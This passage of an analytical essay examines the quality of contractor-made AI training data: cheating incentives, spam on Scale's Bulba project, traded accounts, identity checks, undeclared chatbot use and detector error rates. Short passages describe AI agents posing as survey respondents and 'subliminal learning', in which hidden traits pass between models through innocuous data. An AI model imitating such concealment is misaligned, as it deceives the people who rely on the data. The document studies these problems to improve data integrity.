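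It also leaves out the fear of false accusation. If honest contractors face a chance q of losing their pay and their place by mistake, cheating adds only p - q to the risk, and only that difference deters cheating. If q is 10%, the chance of catching a cheat has to be 12.4% in the steady job and 40% in the insecure one. Wrongful suspensions also drive out honest people and make those who stay, including the honest ones, value the job less.

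### Reviewers and vendors

The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. Suppose a reviewer gets $15 an item, also values an hour at $30, and can approve an item after skimming it for five minutes instead of reading it properly for thirty. Skimming saves $12.50 worth of time, and it can be detected only if someone checks the reviews. A 0.4% chance of detection is enough to deter a reviewer with $3,000 at stake, but deterring one with $100 at stake takes a chance of about 11%.

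Careless reviewing makes cheating safer for contractors. If a careful reviewer would catch 40% of cheated tasks, a contractor who stands to lose $100 has no reason to cheat. If half the reviewers skim and catch nothing, her chance of being caught falls to 20%, and cheating becomes profitable again.

Hurried reviewers can also spoil good work. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described a response being marked down by a reviewer who lacked that expertise. Managers advised workers to raise their average by submitting more good work, because handling an appeal properly took too much labour. A change in Google's instructions for rating Gemini may have had a similar effect. Until late 2024, the instructions encouraged raters to skip specialised answers that they lacked the expertise to judge. Since then, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google has encouraged raters to rate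 the parts they understand.

Vendors face a conflict of their own if the lab pays by accepted volume. Suppose a lab pays $225 for an accepted task and the contractor gets $150, roughly the two-thirds share that Mercor passes on. If the vendor pays for a task, finds it faulty and commissions another, it spends $300 to earn $225, which turns a $75 gross profit into a $75 loss. It can avoid the loss by refusing to pay the first contractor, which is hard on anyone whose work it has misjudged, or by delivering the faulty task and hoping the lab accepts it.

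The lab bears the larger cost if that happens. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per RL task, even a full refund would cover less than a tenth of the wasted computing. The lab may also end up with a worse model.

In the model's terms, a vendor's F is very large, because it could lose a large account. But that deters only the faults that a lab is likely to find and trace to the vendor. Competition for contracts can also push vendors towards speed. A contractor on Google projects recalled that the man in charge told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because they had not yet won the project. The contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how many pay by accepted volume or what penalties they impose.

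### Whether higher pay buys better data

In the model, higher pay reduces cheating only if it exceeds what the contractor could earn elsewhere. Multiplying w, P and F by ten leaves the required chance of detection unchanged. A lawyer paid $400 an hour who could easily bill a client the same rate loses little if dropped.

Experiments give mixed results on whether higher pay improves crowd work, the small tasks that people do online for small fees. Mason and Watts found that raising the fee on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did not tend to improve quality, and Callison-Burch and Dredze observed that better-paid tasks can attract worse work. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) cites both results as its reason for paying the standard rate. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) lists one study in which quality rose significantly with pay, another in which it rose to a point and then fell, and several in which it stayed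 the same.

Studies disagree about whether higher pay improves quality partly because they used different types of task. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), the early studies that found no effect used fairly easy tasks, and in some of them the differences in pay may have been too small to matter. Workers may also have assumed that whatever fee they were shown was fair. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) and another later study used tasks on which extra time or effort could improve the result, and found that financial incentives raised quality. In another experiment, incentives improved the work of moderately engaged workers but had little effect on very engaged or very unengaged ones.

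In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016) asked crowd workers to label emotions and varied the description of the bonus. In their preliminary results, one description improved performance on difficult items, but the choice of description made no difference on easy ones.

The quality of a rubric or worked solution depends on the effort put into it, so the experiments more favourable to higher pay are probably the better guide to expert data. But raising a fee by a few cents for labelling emotions is not much like raising a chemist's rate from $60 to $120 an hour, and no public experiment seems to have varied pay at random within an expert project. Surge advertises some of the highest rates and reportedly did well in customers' audits, but it also selects and manages its contractors differently from its rivals, so its record cannot isolate the effect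 of pay.

Bonuses for accuracy give a more direct incentive than a higher flat rate. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a trial in which 90 people on the platform Prolific each did nine tasks. Two were gold questions, which have known answers, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus. Those who did were also more accurate on average on the other seven tasks. This shows that gold questions can identify careful workers, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone had the same chance to earn it.

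Clearer instructions may improve work as much as higher pay does. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment in which 307 people labelled images under different instructions and financial incentives. Clear rules and extra pay both improved accuracy, but the work took more time. An AI fact checker in Florida told the union's researchers that instructions often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. If this one person's guess is even roughly right, a lab that raises pay without fixing its guidelines will get much the same mistakes.

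Pay most clearly affects who applies. Few practising lawyers will write rubrics for $24 an hour, and paying laymen a bonus will not make their answers expert. But a high rate also gives people an incentive to claim qualifications they do not have, so a vendor that raises its rates has to check credentials more carefully.

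## Spam, false credentials and traded accounts

The best-documented case of a vendor failing to check its contractors is "Bulba Experts", a project that Scale ran to train Google's AI systems. The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about it and reported on them in June 2025, just after Meta bought 49% of Scale. Landymore retells Inc.'s findings at length in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

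### Scale's Bulba project

The trouble lasted 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. Google was supposed to get experts in each field, and the work often required an advanced degree. Scale filled the project with contractors from Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms it owns. A former Remotasks queue manager, who reviewed and approved the work, said nobody did background checks or verified degrees. A former contributor said many people on the project lacked the required degrees.

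The documents describe the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes." Errors in a field like chemistry are harder to catch than gibberish because the reviewer has to know the field, and a vendor that hadn't checked its writers' degrees may well have been short of qualified reviewers too. AI-written text was common enough that Scale advised supervisors to run entries through a detection program.

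Spammers still got paid because Scale had too few people to find them. The former manager recalled that the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the project, who then spammed every task. If each of the 800 submitted five tasks a day and a reviewer could read 40, Scale would need 100 reviewers to read everything. A team of 20 could read only a fifth, and Scale would pay for most of the rest. Some of the people Scale banned came back by hiding their location.

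Scale also told managers to turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Country is a poor substitute for qualifications, since this rule excludes qualified people in those countries and still admits spammers from others. The rule also gives the people it excludes a reason to look for an account registered somewhere else.

Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, called the story full of inaccuracies and said that Scale's safeguards caught spam and removed it before customers received any data (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). His claim about the safeguards is compatible with what the former workers said, because a vendor can pay for spam and delete it before delivery. The documents and interviews are good evidence that a lot of spam entered Scale's pipeline and that Scale paid for some of it. How much reached Google, and whether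 Google trained on it, is unknown. Landymore speculates that it might explain the mistakes in Google's AI search summaries.

Scale has since lost much of that business. Google left after Meta invested in Scale. OpenAI was leaving too, but its spokesperson told Fortune that it had begun to wind down the work before the deal because it needed more specialised data (*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). Meta later found Scale's data below the promised standard and turned to Mercor and Surge, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a post on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website. Scale's identity checks have become much stricter since 2024.

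### The trade in accounts

Vendors pay different rates in different countries and restrict some projects to residents of certain countries. An account registered in Canada is therefore worth more than one registered in Kenya, even if the same person does the same work on both. This has created a market for accounts. The reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers posed as participants in it for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*.

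Some dealers look for residents of rich countries who will lend their personal details, then open accounts in those people's names and sell them. Other accounts are rented, and the registered owner hires somebody abroad to do the tasks and splits the pay with them. When the reporters used a Romanian alias to advertise for workers, offering 40% of the earnings, they spoke to six people in Kenya. One called the offer "not bad" but said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%.

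Traded accounts appeal to both workers and owners because of the money. One seller offered an account that he said paid $35 an hour. A worker on a 40% share would get $14 of that, seven times the $2 an hour that Privacy International cites for the worst-paid Kenyan labelling. The owner would collect the other $21 without doing any of the work. An Indian account was on offer for $25, but few people wanted it because its wages were so low.

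Platform closures add to the supply of workers. Remotasks operated on a large scale in Kenya until it shut down there in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch suggests this is why so many of the people offering to work were Kenyan. They had the experience but no legitimate way to use it. Okeke (2026) similarly describes skilled Nigerians excluded from the most valuable platforms.

Nobody knows how many traded accounts are in use. The WhatsApp group where the reporters made contact had about 1,000 members, and one dealer there claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work. Another man said he managed a team in Kenya and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These claims may be unreliable, because they came from people with something to sell and some of the sellers are swindlers. The reporters paid one seller the agreed $70 for an account, then another $30 on demand. The seller then demanded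 $50 more, and the reporters never got the account.

Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to passages quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider reported them, and said it was still investigating. The main vendors forbid resale and say they have safeguards against it. Internal documents show that Scale had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

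AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work and that Outlier investigates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier had noticed that the company was banning many more people and looking into the Facebook rings.

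People also trade accounts for other gig platforms. Morris (2025), in *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts*, describes drivers' accounts that let buyers skip background checks. A specialist told AlgorithmWatch that undocumented migrants sometimes borrow a friend's delivery account for free, and members of a family may share one. AlgorithmWatch suspects that criminal networks are behind some of the trade in AI training accounts, and one contact invited its reporters to join a credit card fraud. But much of the sharing could be informal, as it sometimes is with delivery accounts.

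### What a traded account does to the data

A traded account doesn't always produce bad data. One Kenyan worker said that Outlier suspends accounts that submit poor answers, so people have to do good work to keep them. A good mathematician in Nairobi may well write better solutions than the Canadian whose name is on the account. But trading the account makes the vendor's record of who wrote each item false, and vendors and labs rely on that record in several ways.

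Sharing or selling accounts makes quality scores less reliable. Suppose two people share an account and do equal amounts of work, and reviewers accept 95% of one person's tasks and 60% of the other's. The vendor sees a single contractor with a score of about 78%, so it cannot reward the better worker or remove the worse one. If a careful contractor earns a high score and then sells the account, the buyer gets the score and any lighter checking that comes with it.

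Country quotas fail in a similar way. One man in Nairobi showed the reporters evidence that he had worked on an Italian account. His speciality was mathematics, where the solver's location makes no difference. If he had used the account on a project asking Italians whether a reply sounds natural, the lab would have recorded a foreigner's guess as a native speaker's judgement.

Labs also treat separate accounts as separate opinions. If 40 of a project's 200 accounts are under one manager, and three accounts chosen at random judge each pair of answers, the manager's accounts will cast at least two of the three votes on about 10% of the pairs. If the manager has told the team to prefer the longer answer, the data will show several people agreeing when only one person decided.

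Account trading also makes bans much less of a deterrent. In the earlier example of a $150 task, a 2.4% chance of detection was enough to deter a contractor with $3,000 in future earnings to lose. If she can replace the account for $70, dismissal costs her little more than that, and the chance of detection has to be about 34% to deter her. The real price is uncertain, because the reporters paid more than $70 and received nothing, but the worker's loss can't be much more than the cost of a new account and the time spent without one. The ban stays with the registered owner, who might be a paid accomplice or somebody whose details were stolen.

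### Whether the experts were for show

A post on Casilli's website makes a more serious accusation against Scale, that it recruited highly educated people as "window dressing" for investors and left them idle while others did the tasks for minimal wages. The post cites a year-long investigation by the media outlet Africa Uncensored that Arends and Cleary published in August 2025. The investigation supports only part of the accusation.

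Between 16 March and 19 July 2025, Arends and Cleary collected 5,770 job adverts for Mindrift, a platform belonging to the data company Toloka. The adverts had only 238 different titles. When they grouped adverts with identical requirements and descriptions, 144 distinct roles remained, according to GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*. Workers described waiting weeks or months for a task. In July, Mindrift celebrated reaching 10,000 members on its Discord server, and one of them, Tasneem, said there was "definitely not enough work" for that many.

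Mindrift said that it advertises each role in many regions, and that it needs a large pool because contributors typically work only a few hours a week. The adverts covered 62 countries, which would explain some repetition. Mindrift must also have repeated adverts within a country, because 577 of them (about 10%) were for the United States alone, four times the number of distinct roles. The reporters saw it take roles down and repost them with little or no change.

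This is good evidence that Mindrift recruited far more people than it had work for. The reporters explain this as labour hedging, in which a company keeps a large pool of workers to help it win contracts. Mindrift partly confirms this on its website, where it promises that if a client wants 50 cybersecurity experts, it will already have vetted them. But a vendor that fills sudden orders for specialists would have idle specialists most of the time even if it meant to use them all.

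The investigation doesn't compare the people who did the tasks with those who had no work. Tasneem saw the same few names getting work, which suggests that Mindrift has favourites, but they could be its best experts. The investigation mentions Scale mainly as another company that advertises in bulk, with more than 42,000 Outlier jobs on LinkedIn on one day in May 2025. Casilli was one of the experts Arends and Cleary interviewed, so his reading of their work doesn't independently confirm it.

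The Bulba documents are better evidence against Scale because they concern people without the required degrees doing work that Google had ordered from experts. They do not show that qualified people were waiting in reserve at the same time. Proving the full accusation would require a vendor's task logs, matched to each worker's pay and verified qualifications, and no such logs are public.

### What identity checks establish

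Outlier now collects far more about its contributors than the queue manager described in 2023. Its current policies cover identity documents, selfies, facial measurements and device identifiers, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). On some projects, a program also captures the contractor's screen about once a minute.

An identity document links an account to a real person and can reveal that one person has opened several accounts. It can't show who does the work afterwards, because the document is still genuine when the owner has rented out the account. A degree certificate has the same weakness, even if the university confirms that the certificate is real.

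Live video is better evidence of who is doing the work, but it shows only that the right person was at the camera for a few seconds, and an expert task can take hours. Mercor's AI interviewer questions applicants on camera, and it asked one of them, Katya, specific questions about her CV, according to 凤凰网. Such an interview tests whether an applicant can talk convincingly about her experience, but unless the vendor repeats it, it doesn't show who is typing a month later.

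In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in four European countries, objecting to advertising trackers and to what noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) calls "invasive biometric verification". Contributors have to send identity documents and face video to a company called Persona, and the complaints say Outlier repeats the checks without explaining why, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Scale called the claims unfounded and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). Scale says the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and keep payments accurate. No regulator has ruled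 on the complaints.

Device checks compare a worker's computer and its location with what the vendor expects. They can expose a ring that runs many accounts without taking up honest workers' time. They also raise suspicion about people who travel, replace a laptop or share one with a relative.

Skill tests measure whether the person at the keyboard can do the work, which matters more directly to the lab. A fraudster who passes a hard chemistry test is at least a competent chemist. But the tests take up honest workers' time, often without pay. Blessing, a Nigerian contractor, spent nearly three months on Mindrift's tests and assessments and another month waiting for her first task. Mindrift blocked her account six months after she joined, with about $140 still in it, and never told her which rule she had broken.

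Even an accurate check can hurt many innocent people, because most contractors are presumably honest. Suppose 5% of 10,000 accounts have been traded, and a check catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 400 traded accounts and 190 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged accounts belong to innocent people. If the vendor repeats the check every month and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 21% of honest contractors at least once in a year. If the errors come from something lasting, such as a face that the software reads badly, the check will flag fewer honest contractors, but it will flag the same ones repeatedly.

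Platforms sometimes ban contractors wrongly. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* covers Scale files that Business Insider found open to the public. Some of the files labelled workers as cheating, and another listed contractors who had been "mistakenly banned". According to Outlier's screen-monitoring notice, dated August 2026, an automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases based on a single image. Contractors may refuse the monitoring, but then can't work on projects that require it.

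Explaining each ban would help people like Blessing, but it would also help the man who lost 40 accounts and told AlgorithmWatch that he couldn't work out what Outlier was detecting. A vendor could keep its detection methods secret and still have a person review every ban before withholding pay.

For expensive work, a vendor could also ask contractors to explain on camera an item they had recently submitted. This tests both their identity and their skill against a particular piece of work. Fifteen minutes of a contractor's time at $50 an hour costs $12.50, plus the examiner's time. That is small next to an RL task priced at $200 to $2,000 but far too much for a single preference comparison.

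## Undeclared AI-written submissions

A contractor can pass every identity check, hold the right degree and still have a chatbot do the task. Published estimates of how often people use AI for paid online work vary from 1% to more than 80%, mainly because researchers studied different platforms and tasks. None of these estimates is based on a frontier lab's training data.

### Measurements on crowd platforms

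The best-known estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), of the Swiss university EPFL, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, and got 46 usable summaries from 44 people. The researchers already had summaries of the same abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They had ChatGPT write more, trained a classifier to tell the human summaries from the AI ones, and ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. It rated 21 as more likely AI-written than not, and 15 as AI-written with at least 98% probability, which gives the published range of 33% to 46%. Because the sample was so small, the confidence intervals stretch from 20% to 61%.

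The researchers also logged keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Of 13 that shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract, it labelled 10 as AI-written, which suggests that workers were pasting in a chatbot's output. But the team had picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The instructions also did not mention AI, so these workers broke no stated rule.

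A month later, a follow-up on the research platform Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), similarly estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. In a second experiment with 720 people, the estimate fell from 28% to 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image. Only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it, so surveys that rely on self-reports probably undercount. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) still puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third.

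The most direct measurement is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the conversations by time to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with at least one submission, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

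Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same as for the rest. In 60 cases the instructions clearly prohibited AI, and all 60 workers got paid. This puts the chance of detection in the earlier model of cheating close to zero, yet most of these workers seldom used a chatbot. That is some evidence that workers' honesty, which the model leaves out, also limits cheating.

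About three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect, so the 1% figure may miss some AI use. The analysis also excluded submissions that took more than two hours. Longer and better-paid submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so 1% may be too low for expert tasks for AI labs, which are both longer and better paid.

Rates of AI use also differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and judged from pasting and similar clues that under 10% of respondents on Prolific had used AI, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases. Some accounts may be run entirely by AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on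 seven platforms failed tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Sehgal and colleagues cite another study's estimate that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

### What researchers and contractors report

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had observed AI use. This figure counts researchers, so someone who noticed one suspicious answer counts the same as someone who threw out half a dataset. It may be too high because people worried about the problem were more likely to respond. It may also be too low because some of the other 56 may have missed AI use, which the most experienced researchers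 reported more often. Six of the 44 said they had kept suspect answers in their data without any special treatment.

Cox's September 2026 report for 404 Media contains the evidence closest to frontier training data. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said people had lost their places for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

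Two of the three worked through Mercor. The company replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes confirmed violators. The contractors' accounts and Mercor's reply are together good evidence that undeclared AI use occurs in real lab projects and that Mercor punishes some of it.

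It doesn't give a rate, because "tons" among thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and dismissals count only the people reviewers caught. A project with strict reviewers could have many dismissals and little AI text in the delivered data, while a lax project could have the reverse. The crowd studies do report rates, but for short, low-paid tasks, often with no ban on AI and usually with no monitoring software. Measuring the rate in frontier data would require auditing a random sample of delivered items against records of how contractors made them, and no lab or vendor has published such an audit. If the pattern on Prolific carries over, a small minority of contractors produce most of the AI-written work, and the rate could vary widely between projects.

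### Effects on each type of data

A model fine-tuned on demonstrations written by a chatbot picks up the chatbot's habits. If the chatbot invents a legal citation and the contractor doesn't check it, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to invent similar ones. A lab trying to remove stock AI phrasing from its model, as OpenAI is with Project Lily, would be paying for more examples of that phrasing.

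When raters copy a chatbot's choices in preference comparisons, the lab records those choices as human preferences. Suppose people are evenly split between a short answer and a long one, but a popular chatbot picks the long one 80% of the time. If a quarter of raters copy the chatbot's choice, the long answer wins 57.5% of comparisons. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then scores the long answer ln(0.575/0.425), or about 0.3 points, higher than the short one. RL will push the language model towards longer answers even though people don't prefer them overall.

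Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation, omit the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. These methods still depend on human preference data, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes, so they would also learn the chatbot's preferences. Raters do use chatbots to make such judgements. In 55% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal response, such as a preference or an evaluation. A rater who does this may think it improves her work, unlike the contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking bad answers.

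A rubric written by a chatbot tends to list what chatbots already do. Suppose it has ten criteria worth a point each, and the model in training meets eight of them on every attempt. Under GRPO, points that every attempt earns don't affect training, so the model learns only from the other two criteria. If one of them rewards a habit, such as ending with a tidy summary, the model learns that habit as strongly as whatever the other criterion measures. The lab paid for criteria that an experienced lawyer or doctor would think of and a chatbot would not, and those are the most likely to be missing.

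Errors in AI-written answer keys are more damaging. If the contractor's chatbot makes the same mistake as the model in training, grading against the key rewards the mistake and penalises any attempt that avoids it.

### Less variety, and a rival's habits

AI-written submissions resemble one another more than human ones do. In the Prolific experiments, Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries the classifier labelled AI-written scored 46% for similarity to one another, compared with 27% for the rest. They worried that the data would lose rare and unusual answers as a result.

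Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first and the later models produced nonsense, a failure known as model collapse. The damage was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original human data in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) avoided collapse by adding model-generated text to the human data, which they kept in full. Vendor data with a few per cent of chatbot text is much closer to these milder conditions, so outright collapse is unlikely. A gradual loss of unusual answers is more plausible, and a lab could easily miss this loss if it scores only the average answer.

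The chatbot may also belong to a competitor. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and a lab whose contractors use a rival's chatbot does a little of it by accident. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the lab whose AI wrote a text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model tested got more than 35% right for texts from eight other labs. The models usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. The researchers suggest distillation as a possible reason. Labs can also distil on purpose, so it is unknown whether contractors played any part.

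Less visible traits can also pass between models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also began to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect did not appear when the two models were built on different base models. A contractor who secretly uses the lab's own chatbot may therefore pass on traits that nobody could detect by reading the submission. A rival's chatbot is more likely to pass on only what is visible in the text.

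### The case for AI help

Labs and researchers routinely train on AI-made data, and say so. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of open reward models, language models labelled preference data under the same guideline as the human annotators, with up to eight labelled examples in each prompt. The paper lists the models used, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and, for harder tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares ways of using AI to find mistakes in preference data. In one, a language model scores both answers, and in another, a committee of reward models votes on whether the recorded choice was wrong. It seems odd for a lab to dismiss a contractor for consulting a model if it lets models overrule human raters.

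AI help can also improve the work. Veselovsky and colleagues used a classifier to label summaries of medical abstracts as AI-written or human. Those labelled AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31% for those labelled human. When the researchers asked people not to use AI, even the summaries that looked human kept fewer keywords. A chemist with a chatbot may catch a dropped minus sign she would have missed, and a good mathematician who writes awkward English can use one to make a proof readable. Of 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when crowd workers should be allowed to use AI, 61 said partial help could be acceptable in some cases, most often for polishing grammar, and only 14 ruled it out entirely.

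These are good reasons for a lab to permit AI on some projects and ask contractors to report it. They don't justify hiding its use, because the value of synthetic data depends on the lab knowing it is synthetic.

A lab that knows which model wrote an item can avoid using that model to check it. If the lab doesn't know, its AI reviewer may approve an error because it would have made the same one. Several contractors who use the same chatbot can also appear to agree independently. If the lab uses the supposedly human data to test its synthetic data, it is partly comparing one chatbot with another.

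If one of their models turned out to be biased, Skywork's developers could remove every label it produced. A lab with undeclared AI text can't do this, because it doesn't know which items to remove or which model wrote them. It also may not know whether it was entitled to use the text. Some model providers set requirements on how customers use their models' output, and a lab can follow these only if it knows where the text came from. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, left Claude out of their experiments because of Anthropic's requirements.

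A lab that doesn't know some submissions are AI-written also overpays for them. If it pays $225 a task for 10,000 tasks and a tenth are secretly AI-written, it spends $225,000 on work it could have generated itself for far less. When the lab later compares this "human" data with synthetic data to decide which to buy, the AI-written tasks may make human data look less valuable than it is.

### How detectors and reviewers judge a text

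A text detector is usually a classifier like the one in the EPFL study. Its developers train it on human-written and AI-written texts to recognize the words and phrasings more common in each. It gives each new text a score, and the user chooses the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising this threshold reduces the number of honest writers wrongly flagged but lets more AI-written text go undetected.

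One of the documents that Cox obtained forbids reviewers on OpenAI projects from using GPTZero or any other AI detector, because "They are not reliable." Reviewers are to weigh the overall pattern instead of any single clue. The contractors said that, besides speed, reviewers look for repetitive words and typical AI punctuation. Reviewers are not allowed to tell a contractor why they suspect AI, since that would make its use easier to hide, but this leaves a wrongly accused contractor with nothing specific to answer.

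There were good reasons to distrust AI detectors in 2023. GPTZero caught only six of the ten ChatGPT summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues tested, and OpenAI's own detector identified 26% of AI-written text. The ban may also have unstated reasons, such as keeping confidential work away from outside companies. It applies to individual reviewers, so a vendor could still run detectors centrally, and Mercor says it has its own detection tools.

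*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that annotators on average cannot reliably recognise AI text, but that people who often use AI for writing can be very good at it. The researchers selected their five experts by testing them first, so the result shows what talented reviewers can do. A vendor that wants reviewers this good would have to test candidates too.

Detectors have improved greatly. Their makers advertise near-perfect scores. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites claims of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for one version of Pangram, a commercial detector, and a false-alarm rate of 0.08% for GPTZero. Some independent tests come close. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both detectors on 200 human texts, and neither made a mistake. Among seven detectors in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained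 LLMs* (2026), Pangram did best and GPTZero second, while Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

The largest recent test of AI-text detection, by Desai and colleagues, used more than 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human-written text. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the results hardly favour the company, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well at $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

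Detection is less accurate when a model has rewritten or polished a person's ideas, which is probably common among contractors. On a smaller sample of such texts, the best general-purpose models recognised the AI prose about 80% of the time. Nakajima and Mizuno tested an earlier version of Pangram on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 models. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on which model had produced them. A detector that works well now may therefore miss text from the next chatbot that contractors adopt.

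Even good detectors disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and Pangram gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written. Error rates also depend on how borderline verdicts are handled. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that counting GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepting low-confidence ones raised false alarms tenfold. Nakajima and Mizuno also cite evidence that detectors flag non-native English writers more often, which matters to vendors that recruit worldwide.

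### How many flagged submissions are honest

Suppose 10% of 10,000 submissions are AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 5% of the human-written ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 AI-written submissions and 450 of the 9,000 human-written ones. A third of the flagged submissions are therefore human-written, even though the detector classifies 94.5% of all submissions correctly.

| AI-written share | Share of AI text caught | False-alarm rate | Flagged submissions that are honest | AI-written submissions missed, of 10,000 in total |
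|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 33% | 100 |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 85% | 10 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 100 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.02% | 1% | 800 |

If AI use is as rare as Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, the same detector is wrong about most of the submissions it flags. The last two rows use the false-alarm rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a flag is strong evidence of AI use. But the detector could still miss most of the AI text if contractors use a model whose output it detects poorly, and a clean result would then be weak evidence that a person wrote the submission.

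As with identity checks, false alarms add up for individuals. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a contractor who submits 50 honest items has a 92% chance of at least one flag if the errors are independent, so dismissing people after a single flag would remove nearly everyone. The honest contractor would get two or three flags on average, while someone who used a chatbot for most of the 50 items would get dozens. A vendor can therefore distinguish the two far better by looking at a contractor's whole record than by judging each item alone, although an honest contractor whose natural style resembles a chatbot's would still be at risk.

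Detectors also need text to analyze. About half of the AI-assisted submissions on Prolific involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, but Prolific's detector screens only open-ended responses. A preference comparison may consist of a single click, which looks the same whether the rater read both answers or asked a chatbot. To tell the difference, a vendor would need a record of how the rater did the work.

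## Honest errors in expert-written tasks, answers and graders

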